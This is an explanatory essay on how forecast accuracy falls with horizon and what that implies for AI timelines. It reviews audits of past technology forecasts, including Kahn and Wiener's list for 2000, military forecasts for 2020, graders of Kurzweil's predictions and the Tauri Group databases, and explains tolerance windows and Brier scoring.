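# How far ahead AI progress can be forecast, judged by the record of past technology forecasts

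## What it means for a forecast to be accurate at a given distance

Technology forecasting means predicting which technologies will exist, when they will arrive, how well they will work and how fast people will adopt them. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) dates its organised form to 1945, when a committee reported to the US Army Air Forces on where wartime technology was heading. The RAND Corporation, set up soon afterwards to advise the Air Force, developed the Delphi survey, in which experts answer a questionnaire, see an anonymous summary of the group's answers and may then revise their own. Individuals had made such forecasts long before 1945. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) recounts that the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the doubling rate of coal extraction and concluded in 1909 that progress would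 resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level, given as a date or a spread of probability over dates. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* puts the start of a loop in which AI improves itself "in the next 2 - 10 years". The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects human and machine intelligence to merge in the mid-2040s. Someone who hears that AI will reach a certain level in 3, 10 or 25 years needs to know how much the length of that interval alone should lower their trust in the date.

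A forecast's horizon is the time between when it is made and the date it is about. Accuracy decay is the fall in accuracy as the horizon lengthens. Few people doubt that some decay exists, but its speed has to be measured, mostly from old forecasts, because testing new 25-year forecasts takes 25 years. A retrospective audit collects old forecasts and checks them against what happened, which requires first deciding what counts as accurate.

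### Whether, when and how much

A forecast can concern whether an event will happen by some date, when it will happen, or how large a quantity will be. A single sentence often makes all three kinds of forecast. Suppose an engineer wrote in 2000 that by 2010 a program would correctly transcribe 95 per cent of the words in ordinary phone calls, but the best program in 2010 got 90 per cent right and none reached 95 per cent until 2012.

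The forecast is wrong if it is read as a claim about whether the event happens by 2010. If it is read as a claim about when, it is off by two years, which may be close enough. A study that scores dates therefore needs a tolerance window, the span of years around the forecast date within which the event still counts as a hit. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) set the window at 30 per cent of the horizon on either side. For the engineer's ten-year forecast, that window runs from 2007 to 2013, so the forecast is a hit. If it is read as a claim about quantity, it is only five percentage points too high, but there are ten wrong words in every hundred, twice as many as the engineer expected.

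The hit rate is the share of checked forecasts that a study counts as correct, so it depends on how much timing error the study allows. That choice also affects how quickly accuracy appears to fall with distance. A proportional window might allow three years either way at a horizon of 10 years and nine years either way at 30. Errors could triple between those horizons without changing the hit rate, while under a fixed three-year window the hit rate would fall steeply on the same data. To judge how many years to allow around a forecast date, a reader needs the timing errors as well as the hit rate.

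One can calculate timing errors only for realised forecasts, meaning those whose event has happened, whether or not on the forecast date. Any average of timing errors therefore leaves out unrealised forecasts, which include some of the worst misses, so the average is too low.

A hit rate also needs a baseline, such as the hit rate of a simple rule or random guess. Mullins assumed an event was equally likely to occur in any year of a 59-year span. Under that assumption, 12 per cent of 10-year forecasts and 32 per cent of 30-year forecasts would fall inside the 30 per cent window by luck. Forecasters with the same hit rate at both distances have therefore shown less skill at the longer one.

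Accuracy can also depend on whether a forecast is about capability, meaning what a technology will be able to do, or deployment, meaning how widely people will use it, buy it or feel its effects in the economy. Mullins gives the example of flying cars. The forecast that they would exist by 2010 came true, since developers had built some by then, but the forecast that they would be commonplace by 2010 did not. Grouping both forecasts under "flying cars" in an audit would obscure this difference.

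### Scoring a probability

A forecast that gives only a single date doesn't show how sure the forecaster is. If the forecaster gives probabilities, we can check calibration, which is how closely those probabilities match how often the events happen. Kolassa's *The Brier score and its decomposition* illustrates this with 64 forecasts. Nine of the 12 events given a probability of 75 per cent happened, which is perfect calibration. Two of the eight events that the forecaster had called impossible also happened.

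The usual overall measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Take a forecaster who gives 80 per cent to each of two events, only one of which happens:

- the event that happened: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
- the event that did not: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

The average is 0.34. Answering 50 per cent to everything always earns 0.25, so this forecaster would have done better to shrug.

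The meteorologist Glenn Brier wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by hedging or bluffing. If someone believes an event has probability *p* but states *q*, the score they should expect is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which simplifies to (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The second part is out of their hands. The first is zero only when they state what they believe. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, also supplied a natural baseline. Rain fell on three of his ten sample occasions, so a forecaster with no ability to tell one occasion from another would have done best to say 30 per cent every time. That earns 0.21 on the modern scale, against roughly 0.10 for the actual forecasts. (Brier's own figures are double these, because he added up the errors for rain and for no rain.)

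A forecaster who gives a 30 per cent chance of rain every day, in a place where it rains on 30 per cent of days, is perfectly calibrated but gives little help to someone choosing a day to be outdoors. The forecasts lack resolution, the ability to separate likelier cases from less likely ones. Kolassa splits the Brier score into a penalty for poor calibration, a credit for resolution and a term for how uncertain the events were. The split matters for long horizons because accuracy can decay in two ways. A forecaster who knows less about 2050 than about 2030 can move their probabilities towards the base rate, the frequency with which events of that kind usually happen. Resolution then falls and the score gets worse, but events given a 30 per cent chance still happen about 30 per cent of the time. If the forecaster stays as confident as before, calibration fails too, and the probabilities mislead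 anyone who relies on them. For a level of AI that nobody has yet reached, it isn't obvious which base rate to use.

### Why old forecasts are hard to learn from

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for evidence on forecasts of ten years or more. He did this for a grant-maker that wanted to know how far to rely on its own forecasts. He found a few large audits, commissioned another (the Mullins study), and concluded that it was hard to learn much of value from any of them. He gave seven reasons: vague wording, missing outcome data, no stated probabilities, no baseline, weak incentives, no way to isolate causes, and doubtful relevance to the forecasts he cared about.

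Old forecasts are easy to check when the quantity has been measured regularly. One from 1972 put the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air at 380 parts per million by 2000. Annual averages from NOAA (2024), the US agency that monitors the atmosphere, were 369.71 in 2000, 379.98 in 2005 and 382.09 in 2006. As a yes-or-no claim, the forecast was wrong. Its timing was off by about six years on a 28-year horizon, which is within a tolerance of 30 per cent of the horizon. The forecast concentration was less than 3 per cent too high, but this understates the error because most of the carbon dioxide was already there in 1972. The forecast rise was about 24 per cent larger than the real one. Even so, a straight line through the 1959 and 1972 readings would have given about 352 for 2000, a larger error in the other direction.

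A 1964 forecast said that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. Muehlhauser points out that it comes true in different decades depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people. Auditors can impose definitions, as Mullins does by counting "soon" as one to five years and "significant" as more than 15 per cent. This makes the scoring consistent, but the definitions may not match what the forecasters meant. Alternatively, a forecaster can name a judge in advance to rule on the outcome, though the grant-maker Open Philanthropy says this is often too expensive, and the forecaster is then partly predicting how the judge will rule. AI timelines also depend on loosely defined terms. Fisher and Severini use "artificial general intelligence" for AI that can match or surpass human intelligence across a range of tasks,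 and they say this is not a very precise definition. Two people could accept it and still disagree by years about when such AI had arrived.

Even a precisely worded forecast can't be scored if nobody recorded the outcome. One forecast from 1980 was that 400 cities would pass a million inhabitants by 2000, but the auditors found two sources, and neither gave a count for that year. Other forecasts couldn't be scored because they were about Yugoslavia and the Soviet Union, which had since broken up.

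A subtler difficulty arises when a forecast gives no probability. Four years before he oversaw the first nuclear chain reaction, the physicist Enrico Fermi called such a reaction a "remote possibility", which is often cited as an expert blunder. *Failures in technology forecasting*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that when someone asked him for a number, he said 10 per cent. Events with that probability happen one time in ten, so the reaction's success doesn't show that his estimate was wrong. A commenter on the essay replied that an estimate so badly worded misleads listeners about as much as a wrong one. That seems fair, but the fault is then in the wording, and it can be avoided by asking for a number.

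Without a baseline, a forecaster can get a good record by making easy forecasts, such as Muehlhauser's example that world population will exceed five billion in ten years. The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided this in his tournaments by offering fixed sets of answers, so that he knew how often a random guess would be right.

Forecasters had little incentive to be accurate because hardly anyone planned to check their forecasts. Muehlhauser found no sign that the people who ran even the best-known long-range forecasting exercises, or their funders, ever scored them. The roboticist Rodney Brooks is a recent exception. He published dated predictions about AI, self-driving cars and space on 1 January 2018, and in *Predictions Scorecard* (Brooks 2019) he undertook to score them every year for 32 years. *The promises and pitfalls of long-term forecasting* discusses a recent tournament that tried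 to avoid the wait by having participants predict one another's views. The results are available immediately, but they measure participants' knowledge of one another.

A difference in hit rate between short-range and long-range forecasts may have little to do with distance if different people made them about different subjects. For example, the 20-year forecasts in a collection might come from government planners writing about population, and the 3-year forecasts from engineers writing about chips. Ideally, the same people would answer the same questions at several horizons.

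Muehlhauser's last worry was that Tetlock's findings might not apply to the forecasts Muehlhauser's colleagues made. Those forecasts were written quickly, often loosely, and sometimes about events with no precedent, whereas Tetlock's questions were precise and came from areas where base rates existed. An AI timeline may be carefully made, but it too concerns something unprecedented.

### The forecasts people remember

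Muehlhauser observes that most arguments about long-range forecasting consist of anecdotes. Optimists list old predictions that look prescient, and pessimists list embarrassing ones. Neither list is a representative sample, because people repeat the forecasts that turned out spectacularly right or wrong, but not the thousands of middling ones. This survivorship bias can make past forecasts seem either more or less accurate than they were.

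Choosing whom to believe by who predicted a past extreme event is unreliable. In *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, the business-school professors Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang use a formal model and data from experiments and professional forecasts to show that correctly predicting such an event can be a sign of poor judgment. Someone who predicts a revolution every year will eventually be right. Judging forecasters by that one success would favor this person over more careful forecasters who thought a revolution unlikely and were usually right.

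Anecdotes can still help set a minimum for how often surprises happen. Another commenter on the LessWrong essay argued that if history holds only about a hundred technologies as important as the aeroplane and the atomic bomb, and those two surprised nearly everyone, then at least 2 per cent of technologies that important come as a surprise. This doesn't show how often experts are wrong in general, or how that rate changes with distance.

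### What different kinds of evidence can repair

Muehlhauser was looking for a single study free of all the main defects, and he knew of none. Several bodies of evidence with different defects may still be informative when combined.

Rating every forecast on a published list reduces survivorship bias, because forgotten forecasts are counted too. For Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), a panel rated all hundred innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had listed in 1967 as very likely before the end of the century. The panel still had to interpret the wording. Databases that pool forecasts from many documents partly address this with written rules for vague terms. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013), Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues also assessed how much interpretation each forecast needed before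 it could be measured. Pooling gives enough cases to compare accuracy at different horizons. The auditors can also calculate a random-guess baseline, though Muehlhauser did not find theirs convincing.

Repeated expert surveys help with the problem of causes, because the organisers put similar questions to similar people in the same format each time. Forecasting tournaments remove the most obstacles, because the questions are precise, forecasters state probabilities that they know will be scored, and their scores can be compared with chance. The tournaments' main weakness is relevance, since their questions have mostly been about politics and economics.

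In a hindcast, a method is given only data up to some past date and forecasts the years after it. *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* tests six statistical models this way on ten economic variables, at horizons of 10 and 25 years. Wording and missing data no longer matter, and the models produce full probability distributions. The same method is used at every horizon, so the effect of distance is not confused with differences between forecasters. But hindcasts work only for things that have been measured for decades, and a researcher in the present picks which series and models to test.

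The best evidence on whether the record of past technology forecasts applies to AI comes from AI forecasts whose dates have passed. Fewer of these exist at the distances that matter most. Dan Luu writes in *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy* that only a tiny fraction of the people now making predictions 10 to 50 years out have a track record.

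## Lists of predictions judged decades later

In the simplest kind of audit, judges take a published list of predictions whose target year has passed and decide which came true. The hundred innovations in Albright's audit come from *The Year 2000*, Kahn and Wiener's 1967 book. The book drew on five years of work at the Hudson Institute, a research organisation Kahn had co-founded, and made him the leading figure in what people then called futurology.

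### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Richard Albright had eight experts independently rate each of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts on a five-point scale. A 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 a good prediction that had come true, and a 3 a prediction that hadn't come true yet but might. A 4 meant the prediction was wrong, and a 5 meant the judge wondered what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower. Muehlhauser (2016) reports in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* that about 45 per cent met this standard. Similarly, Wise (1976) found in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* that fewer than half of a set of older American predictions had come true or were on their way to doing so.

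The judges gave their best ratings to cheap high-capacity communication, pervasive business use of computers, satellite broadcasts direct to the home, and multiple uses for lasers. They gave their worst to short- and long-term human hibernation, nuclear explosives for excavation and mining, and cheap ground-based defence against ballistic missiles.

Under Albright's cut-off, a forecast can fail even if most of the judges thought it had come true. If seven judges gave a forecast a 2 and the eighth gave it a 3, the average would be 2.125 and the forecast would fail. It would pass only if one of the seven had given it a 1 instead, which meant finding it impressive as well as correct. Because the scale combines whether a forecast came true with how impressive it was, 45 per cent may understate the share that most of the panel thought had happened. Muehlhauser notes that averaging the ratings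 is technically improper but guesses, without access to the raw ratings, that it made little difference to the overall result.

Kahn and Wiener did not give each innovation a probability. They wrote that for each one "a responsible opinion can be found to argue a great likelihood" of success before 2000, and that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of these estimates. This could mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the hundred innovations to happen, or only that they thought 90 to 95 of them had a great likelihood, which might be as low as 65 per cent each. Muehlhauser prefers the first reading because the book also lists 25 "less likely" innovations, which Kahn and Wiener described as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That range covers probabilities from about 17 to 83 per cent, so everything on the main list should have been above 83 per cent.

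Kahn and Wiener were overconfident on either reading. Someone who gives 90 per cent to each of a hundred forecasts, 45 of which come true, gets a Brier score of 0.45. Giving each forecast 65 per cent would score 0.29. Both are worse than the 0.25 for answering 50 per cent throughout. For comparison, Muehlhauser cites a review in which untrained people who said they were 90 per cent sure of their answers to general-knowledge questions were right 70 to 80 per cent of the time. Kahn and Wiener wrote that they were not trying to "predict" any particular aspect of the future, but Muehlhauser thinks most readers would take hundreds of the book's statements as predictions. Nobody in 1967 polled other experts on the same hundred items, so we don't know whether 45 per cent was a good result for the time.

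### Military technology in 2020

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, found that forecasts from the 1990s about warfare in 2020 did much better. They took 81 statements from five sources: a news magazine article, a think-tank report, a book by the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon, a US Army project and a novel by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior scientists marked the statements in their own fields from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). Where the marks differed, Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing one, giving special consideration to the assessors who knew the field best. The 81 statements averaged 0.76.

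Kott and Perconti counted a forecast as entirely true if, by 2020, anyone in any technologically developed country had built the system and qualified it through tests, offered it for sale, or put it into use, even experimentally. They chose this readiness test because armies often don't field a weapon until they need it, which depends on politics as much as on technology. The scores therefore mostly measure how well people forecast capabilities, and the test is generous because one such system is enough.

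Many of the original forecasts came with caveats, which Kott and Perconti removed. Where a writer had said that a technology might be available by 2020 if some line of research went well, they rewrote this as a statement that it would be available. Assessors could then mark forecasters down for definite predictions they had never made. But forecasters also got full credit for things they had only called possible, and a writer who mentions everything that might happen will be right quite often. O'Hanlon contributed to 33 of the statements, more than anyone else, and his book discussed its uncertainties at length. Without the caveats, we cannot use the 0.76 to judge whether the forecasters were as sure as they should have been, which is where Kahn and Wiener went most clearly wrong.

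The assessors also judged the forecasts about two years before the target date. Forecasters got credit for a system that became ready in 2019 or 2020 only if the assessors predicted it, so judging early probably lowered the score a little. Including some forecasts that were really about 2025 probably lowered it too.

A bigger worry is that all ten assessors were civilian employees of the US Army. Kott was chief scientist of the Army Research Laboratory and Perconti its director, and they conclude that long-range forecasts are accurate enough to guide spending on long-range research. Some of the forecasters had also worked for the institutions that decide what to develop, so the forecasts may have influenced the spending that later made them come true. This matters most for the paper's highest figure, 89 per cent, which is the share of statements about areas where research had made significant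 advances and was still attracting investment. That share partly measures what armed forces chose to fund. Kott and Perconti count 81 per cent of the statements as scoring at least a half and 73 per cent as scoring more than a half.

Several predictions were also fairly safe at the time. One was that computers would be widely used on the battlefield. Another was that satellites and radar planes like JSTARS would track enemy forces, though the United States had already flown JSTARS in the 1991 Gulf War. Someone who assumed in 1995 that most systems in development would eventually work might have scored nearly as well as the experts, but nobody tested that baseline.

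Kott and Perconti think another limitation of their study is more profound. They graded the predictions forecasters made without counting the developments they missed. A forecaster who correctly described ten new weapons but overlooked ten equally important ones would get a perfect score. Albright's hit rate has the same limitation, as does any hit rate calculated only from a list of predictions.

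### One forecaster, several graders

Only one panel graded each of those lists. Several people have graded Ray Kurzweil's predictions, so we can see how much the result depends on the grader.

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil described life in 2009, 2019 and later years. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, by the journalist John Rennie, he first counted 108 predictions for 2009 and said that 89 were entirely correct and 13 essentially correct. In his later report, *How My Predictions Are Faring*, he counted 147 and rated 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The top two categories add up to the 86 per cent that his admirers often repeat. *Ray Kurzweil Defends His Predictions* (2012) quotes his rule that a prediction was essentially correct if it came true in 2010 or 2011. In *More on technological forecasting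 accuracy*, another futurist rated a set of his own forecasts from the 1990s as 66 per cent correct and 22 per cent essentially correct, which is almost the same total.

Outside assessors rated the predictions less favourably. Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, divided the 2009 predictions into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate them on a scale from true to false. Nine volunteers made 531 assessments, of which 42 per cent were "true" or "weakly true" and 46 per cent "false" or "weakly false". A separate group, from the volunteering site Youtopia, gave lower ratings. Luu graded 59 of Kurzweil's predictions from a list on Wikipedia and found four correct.

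| Grader | Predictions | Share counted as right |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, first count | 108 for 2009 | 94% entirely or essentially correct |
| Kurzweil, second count | 147 for 2009 | 86% entirely or essentially correct |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 42% true or weakly true |
| Youtopia volunteers | 171 for 2009 | 30% true or weakly true |
| Luu | 59, for dates up to 2019 | 7% correct |

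Graders who agree on the facts can still reach opposite verdicts. *Disappointment in the Future* quotes one of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 as "Computer displays built into eyeglasses are also used." Kurzweil counted it as correct. According to IEEE Spectrum, he argued that some such displays existed and that he had never said they would be the majority, or even common. Luu marked it wrong. He accepted that someone was probably using them, but pointed out that pilots had head-mounted displays in 1999, which means that on Kurzweil's reading the prediction was already true when he made it.

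Armstrong's instructions to his volunteers could have supported either mark. He told them to give no benefit of the doubt for ambiguity, and to ask whether someone in 1999 could have profited from believing the prediction. An investor who took it to mean there would be a market for smart glasses by 2009 would have lost money, which suggests marking it false. But he also told them not to penalise trivial predictions, and gave "Computers will get faster" as a true one. So a volunteer who thought Kurzweil meant only that a few people would use such displays could have marked it true. Luu's reading seems closer to what a reader in 1999 would have understood, since the sentence comes from a description of how life would be different.

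Graders also differ over what counts as one prediction. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong treated this as two statements, and one of his assessors marked the first false and the second true, so the forecast scored 50 per cent even though intelligent roads had not arrived. Luu, by contrast, treated Kurzweil's forecast of personal computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books as one prediction, and marked it wrong because only the book-sized computers had come true.

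The 86 and the 7 per cent are not grades for the same set of predictions, either. More than half of the items on Luu's list were for 2019, and Kurzweil's 2019 predictions did worse with other graders too. When Armstrong repeated his exercise for that year, the volunteers rated 12 per cent of the predictions true and another 12 per cent weakly true, according to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*

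Luu thinks even these figures overstate Kurzweil's accuracy. He objects that Armstrong added up all the ratings although the raters had skipped statements as they pleased, and that he should have averaged the ratings for each statement first. By that method, only 3 of the 105 statements about 2019 round to "true". The objection about skipping seems overstated, because 24 of the 34 volunteers for 2019 rated every statement, and each volunteer for 2009 worked through the statements in a random order with very few departures from it. Luu's method is also biased, because disagreement pulls averages towards the middle. If 29 of 34 people rate a statement true and five rate it false, the average is 1.59 on a scale where 1 is true and 2 is weakly true, so the statement rounds to "weakly true". Only 32 statements scored as "false" by this method, although more than half of the individual ratings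 were "false". Luu is right that the 2009 data are thin, with about three ratings per statement.

Luu graded the predictions alone, and left a few unchecked because Kurzweil's accuracy was already so low that he didn't think they mattered. He acknowledges that counting some doubtful cases as correct could bring the score to 7 out of 62, or 11 per cent. Some of the correct predictions were easy. For example, Kurzweil predicted that there would be no global economic collapse by 2019, and that cochlear implants would be widely used, when their use had been growing slowly for years.

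### Near misses and the case for trusting futurists

A similar disagreement concerns predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. The consultancy Arb Research collected the predictions and marked each as unambiguously right, unambiguously wrong, or "ambiguous or near miss". It checked the marks and offered a bounty to anyone who found a mistake. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, used the results in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems … Fine* (2022), where he compared only the predictions marked unambiguously right or wrong.

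Luu would leave out only the ambiguous cases and count near misses as misses. If 40 out of a hundred predictions are right, 40 are wrong and 20 are near misses, Karnofsky's method gives a hit rate of 50 per cent and Luu's gives 40. Luu would also not grade some of the predictions that Arb marked as right. One was a string of questions about what computers might do to professional sport, and another said that computers "may well" be used to foster human creativity, which would be true whatever happened. Even after Luu's corrections, the three writers did much better than the professional futurists he graded himself.

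Karnofsky argued that if the writers did tolerably well with casual guesses, no probabilities and little reasoning, then people today who spend thousands of hours on a forecast and train themselves in calibration should do better. Luu doesn't think the record was tolerable, and he doesn't think stating probabilities helps when the forecaster lacks detailed knowledge of the subject. Whether the record was tolerable depends partly on what the near misses were. They are fairly good evidence that long-range forecasting works if most were events that arrived a few years late, but not if they were technologies that arrived in a much weaker form. Putting near misses and ambiguous cases in a single category makes it impossible to tell which they were from the totals.

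Luu's comparison has a selection problem, which he acknowledges. He took his futurists from a list on Wikipedia so that he couldn't choose them to suit a conclusion. The best of those he could score, Patrick Dixon, got 10 per cent, and the physicist Michio Kaku got 3 per cent on the half of his book that Luu read. But Luu had to rely on memory to find people who had done well. One was the programmer Steve Yegge, who in 2004 made nine predictions, mostly about the next five to ten years, and got 50 per cent on a strict reading. Luu attributes this to deep knowledge of the field. That may be right, but looking only at what successful forecasters have in common misses the knowledgeable people who were wrong. Luu mentions one, the Microsoft chief executive Steve Ballmer, who saw "no chance" that the iPhone would win a significant share of the market.

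The economist Bryan Caplan has the highest score on Luu's page, and reports winning 23 bets out of 23. He mostly waits for other people to say something extreme and then bets against it. He bet that no large country would leave the European Union before January 2020, and won by a month. The method is sound, but it will hardly ever identify a major change before it becomes likely.

### Why computing did better

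Albright's most interesting result is how much accuracy varied by field. According to a summary of the study by Bell Labs, his employer, about 80 per cent of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, against 50 per cent or less in each of the other eight fields, which included health, materials, defence and aerospace. Taken alone, this result could be luck. The hundred forecasts average about 11 per field, and if computing had 11, nine correct would be 82 per cent. If every forecast had a 45 per cent chance of being correct, at least one of nine fields with 11 forecasts each would still have nine or more correct about one time in eight.

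The military forecasts make luck a less likely explanation. Kott and Perconti found that 38 statements about sensing, command and control, and cyber and electronic warfare had a mean score of 0.87, while 43 statements about weapons, protection and vehicles had a mean of 0.65. If the two groups were equally predictable, a gap in the share of successful forecasts as large as the one they found would arise by chance 0.4 per cent of the time if half marks count as successes, and 3.5 per cent if they don't. These percentages assume that the statements are independent, but many in the first group describe drones, sensors and networks in slightly different words, so if one came true the others probably did too.

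The physical group also contains contradictory forecasts, because Kott and Perconti pooled the work of several writers. One forecast was that a high-power laser on a combat aircraft would shoot down other aircraft, and another was that no ground or air platform would have laser weapons. Two forecasts about electromagnetic guns conflict in a similar way, so at least one forecast in each pair had to be wrong. These contradictions explain little of the gap. If exactly one forecast in each pair was right, removing all four would raise the physical group's average only from 0.65 to about 0.67.

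Albright thinks computing was easier to forecast because, by 1967, people could already see its capabilities rising and its costs falling at a steady rate. Falling costs also let more people experiment and contribute, which sustains the trend. Kahn and Wiener could reason from this trend that every business would end up with cheap computers, but nobody had a similar trend to extrapolate for human hibernation.

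This is not the whole explanation, because later forecasters who relied on the same trend did poorly. Kurzweil, Kaku and Dixon all expected rapid progress in computing to continue, and Luu gave none of them more than 10 per cent. Luu recalls that by the time Kurzweil was writing about a double exponential in computer performance, undergraduate classes were teaching that the easy gains in processor speed were about to end. Dixon was roughly right that phone lines would get cheaper but wrongly concluded that homes would have a great many of them. Forecasters can use a cost trend to predict what people will be able to afford, but they have to work out separately what people will do with it.

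Forecasters also have trouble telling in advance which trends will last. In *Future Shock* (1970), Alvin Toffler invited readers to extrapolate the top speed of human travel, which had gone from 100 miles per hour in the 1880s to 400 in 1938, 800 in 1958 and 18,000 in orbit. At the time, this growth was as impressive as the progress in computing, but it did not continue. Albright advises forecasters to look for sustained trends in the underlying technology, but he could see which trends had lasted because he was writing after 2000.

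Some of the difference between fields may come from how the predictions were worded. "Pervasive business use of computers" can come true in many more ways than hibernation for months. Kurzweil's computing predictions were far more specific than Kahn and Wiener's, down to the size of the device and where people would wear it, and they did far worse over a shorter period. Kott and Perconti's readiness test may also have favored information systems, because building and testing a new sensor network usually costs less than building and testing a new tank. Albright's explanation fits the years from 1967 to 2000 well enough. In later forecasts, computing seems to have been easier to predict only if the forecaster stayed general and the trend held.

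### Why one target year cannot show decay

All of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts have a horizon of 33 years. Their 45 per cent hit rate cannot show how accuracy declines with horizon, because there is no hit rate at 10 or 20 years to compare it with. The military forecasts have different horizons, since they were made between 1991 and 2000 for roughly the same date, but only 12 of the statements drew on the 1991 novel, and Kott and Perconti declined to compare the sources.

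Comparing different lists shows little about how accuracy changes with the length of the forecast. Kurzweil's 10-year predictions scored 42 per cent with Armstrong's volunteers, the military forecasts scored 76 per cent at 20 to 29 years, and Kahn and Wiener's scored 45 per cent at 33 years. The scores rise steeply with forecast length and then fall, probably because the lists differ in subject, wording and marking.

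Lists of things that will happen *by* some year have a further problem, because a later deadline gives each event more time to occur. If an invention has a 3 per cent chance of arriving in any given year, it has a 26 per cent chance of arriving within 10 years and a 63 per cent chance within 33. Someone who forecast many such inventions would have a higher hit rate at the longer horizon without knowing anything more about the future. Judges could mark the same list again 10 or 20 years later to see how late the late arrivals were, but that wouldn't show how the same people would have done with a nearer deadline.

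Kurzweil's 1999 book comes closest to a real test of how accuracy changes over longer horizons, because he made predictions for 2009 and 2019 in the same year using the same method, and Armstrong organised the grading of both sets on the same five-point scale. Ratings of true or weakly true fell from 42 per cent of the total at 10 years to 24 per cent at 20, while ratings of false or weakly false rose from 46 to 67 per cent.

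Part of that fall may come from the grading. Armstrong gave the 2009 predictions two years' grace, a fifth of their horizon, but gave the 2019 predictions none, and most of the volunteer graders were different people. The 2019 predictions were also bolder, and included phone calls with projected three-dimensional images and fully convincing virtual touch. But this boldness is hard to separate from the longer horizon, because someone who expects exponential progress will predict much larger changes for a later date. If a forecaster expects performance to double every year and it doubles every 18 months, the forecast will be about 10 times too high after 10 years and about 100 times too high after 20.

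## Databases that pool hundreds of forecasts

Measuring how accuracy declines as forecasts look further ahead requires forecasts with many different horizons, all scored under the same rule. The Tauri Group, a US analytics firm that later became part of BryceTech, built the main databases of this kind. Its first client was the Pentagon's research and engineering office, which wanted to compare new forecasting methods with a record of past accuracy.

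The firm's work led to three studies. Mullins, who worked on all of them, writes that the first round in 2011 covered 300 technology forecasts and led to the 2013 paper by Fye and colleagues. In 2012 she wrote a report on a larger sample for the Office of the Secretary of Defense. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), her team drew 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and could verify 1,055 of them. Her 2018 study, which Muehlhauser commissioned, is smaller and covers only forecasts of ten years or more, on economics, population, energy and the environment as well as technology.

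### How a sentence becomes a hit or a miss

In 1975, NASA forecast that in 2000, life-support systems that recycled everything could keep large crews alive in space or on the Moon. Before scoring a statement like this, the analysts in the 2018 study extracted it from its document and checked that the date and the event were specific enough to look for. They used a written lexicon to decide which statements counted as forecasts. Anything that "will", "should" or is "likely" to happen counted as a firm forecast, but anything that "may" or "could" happen was excluded. They split a statement that made two claims into two forecasts.

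Next, the analysts coded the forecast's attributes. This one was about technology, came from a US government document, had a horizon of more than 20 years and relied on qualitative trend analysis, meaning that experts had judged where existing trends would lead. The analysts then looked for evidence of whether and when the event had happened, in two independent sources if possible, and a senior analyst checked the result. They verified 435 of the 761 assessable forecasts and left out the rest because they ran short of time or couldn't find good enough evidence, so the database over-represents subjects with good records.

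Finally, they compared the dates. NASA's forecast looked 25 years ahead, and 30 per cent of that is seven and a half years, so it would have counted as a hit if such a system had appeared between mid-1992 and mid-2007. Nobody had built one by 2018, so it was a miss.

The rule was different for forecasts that gave a range of dates, which counted as correct if the event happened at any time in the range. NASA also forecast that between 1975 and 2000 the US space program would collect more data in space than it had in 1974. This could hardly have failed, and it probably came true within a few years. The analysts recorded it as coming true in 1988, half a year from the middle of the range, and classed it as a successful forecast of more than 20 years.

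### A steep fall in one study and none in another

Fye and colleagues tested nine attributes of a forecast and found that only its method and time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. The hit rates attributed to their study are about 38 per cent for forecasts of one to five years, 39 per cent for six to ten years, and 14 per cent beyond that. According to New Space Economy, the 2012 report used a larger sample and found an earlier drop, with short-term forecasts more accurate than both medium-term and long-term ones.

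The 2018 study found no decline among forecasts of ten years or more. The table gives its hit rates, each with the range in which the true rate would probably lie if the group were a random sample of similar forecasts. The last column gives the chance, under the study's model, that a random date would fall inside the tolerance window.

| Horizon | Hits | Hit rate | 95% range | Hit rate of a random guess |
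|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 16 of 47 | 34% | 20–48% | 12% |
| 11–20 years | 42 of 128 | 33% | 25–41% | 13–22% |
| More than 20 years | 94 of 260 | 36% | 30–42% | 23–38% |

The ranges come from the usual formula for a proportion, in which the margin on either side is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For the ten-year forecasts, *p* is 0.34 and *n* is 47, so the margin is 13.5 percentage points. The hit rate was 2 points higher for forecasts beyond 20 years than for ten-year forecasts, but the margin on that difference is about 15 points, so the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 13 points to a rise of 17.

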